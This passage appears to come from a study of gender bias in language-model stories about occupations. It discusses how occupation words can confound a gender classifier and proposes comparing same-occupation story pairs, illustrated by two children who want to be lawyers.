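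Part of the English result could come from the occupations themselves. If most stories about nurses feature women, a classifier can use words about hospitals to guess the gender. As a precaution, the researchers kept each model's texts about an occupation together, but the classifier could still learn from another model's texts about the same job. Static vectors have the same problem. Comparing only stories about the same occupation would separate the effect of gender from that of occupation. In one such pair, both children want to be lawyers. The girl holds a trial in her treehouse over cookies that her brother may have taken, while the boy holds his at the school's career day.
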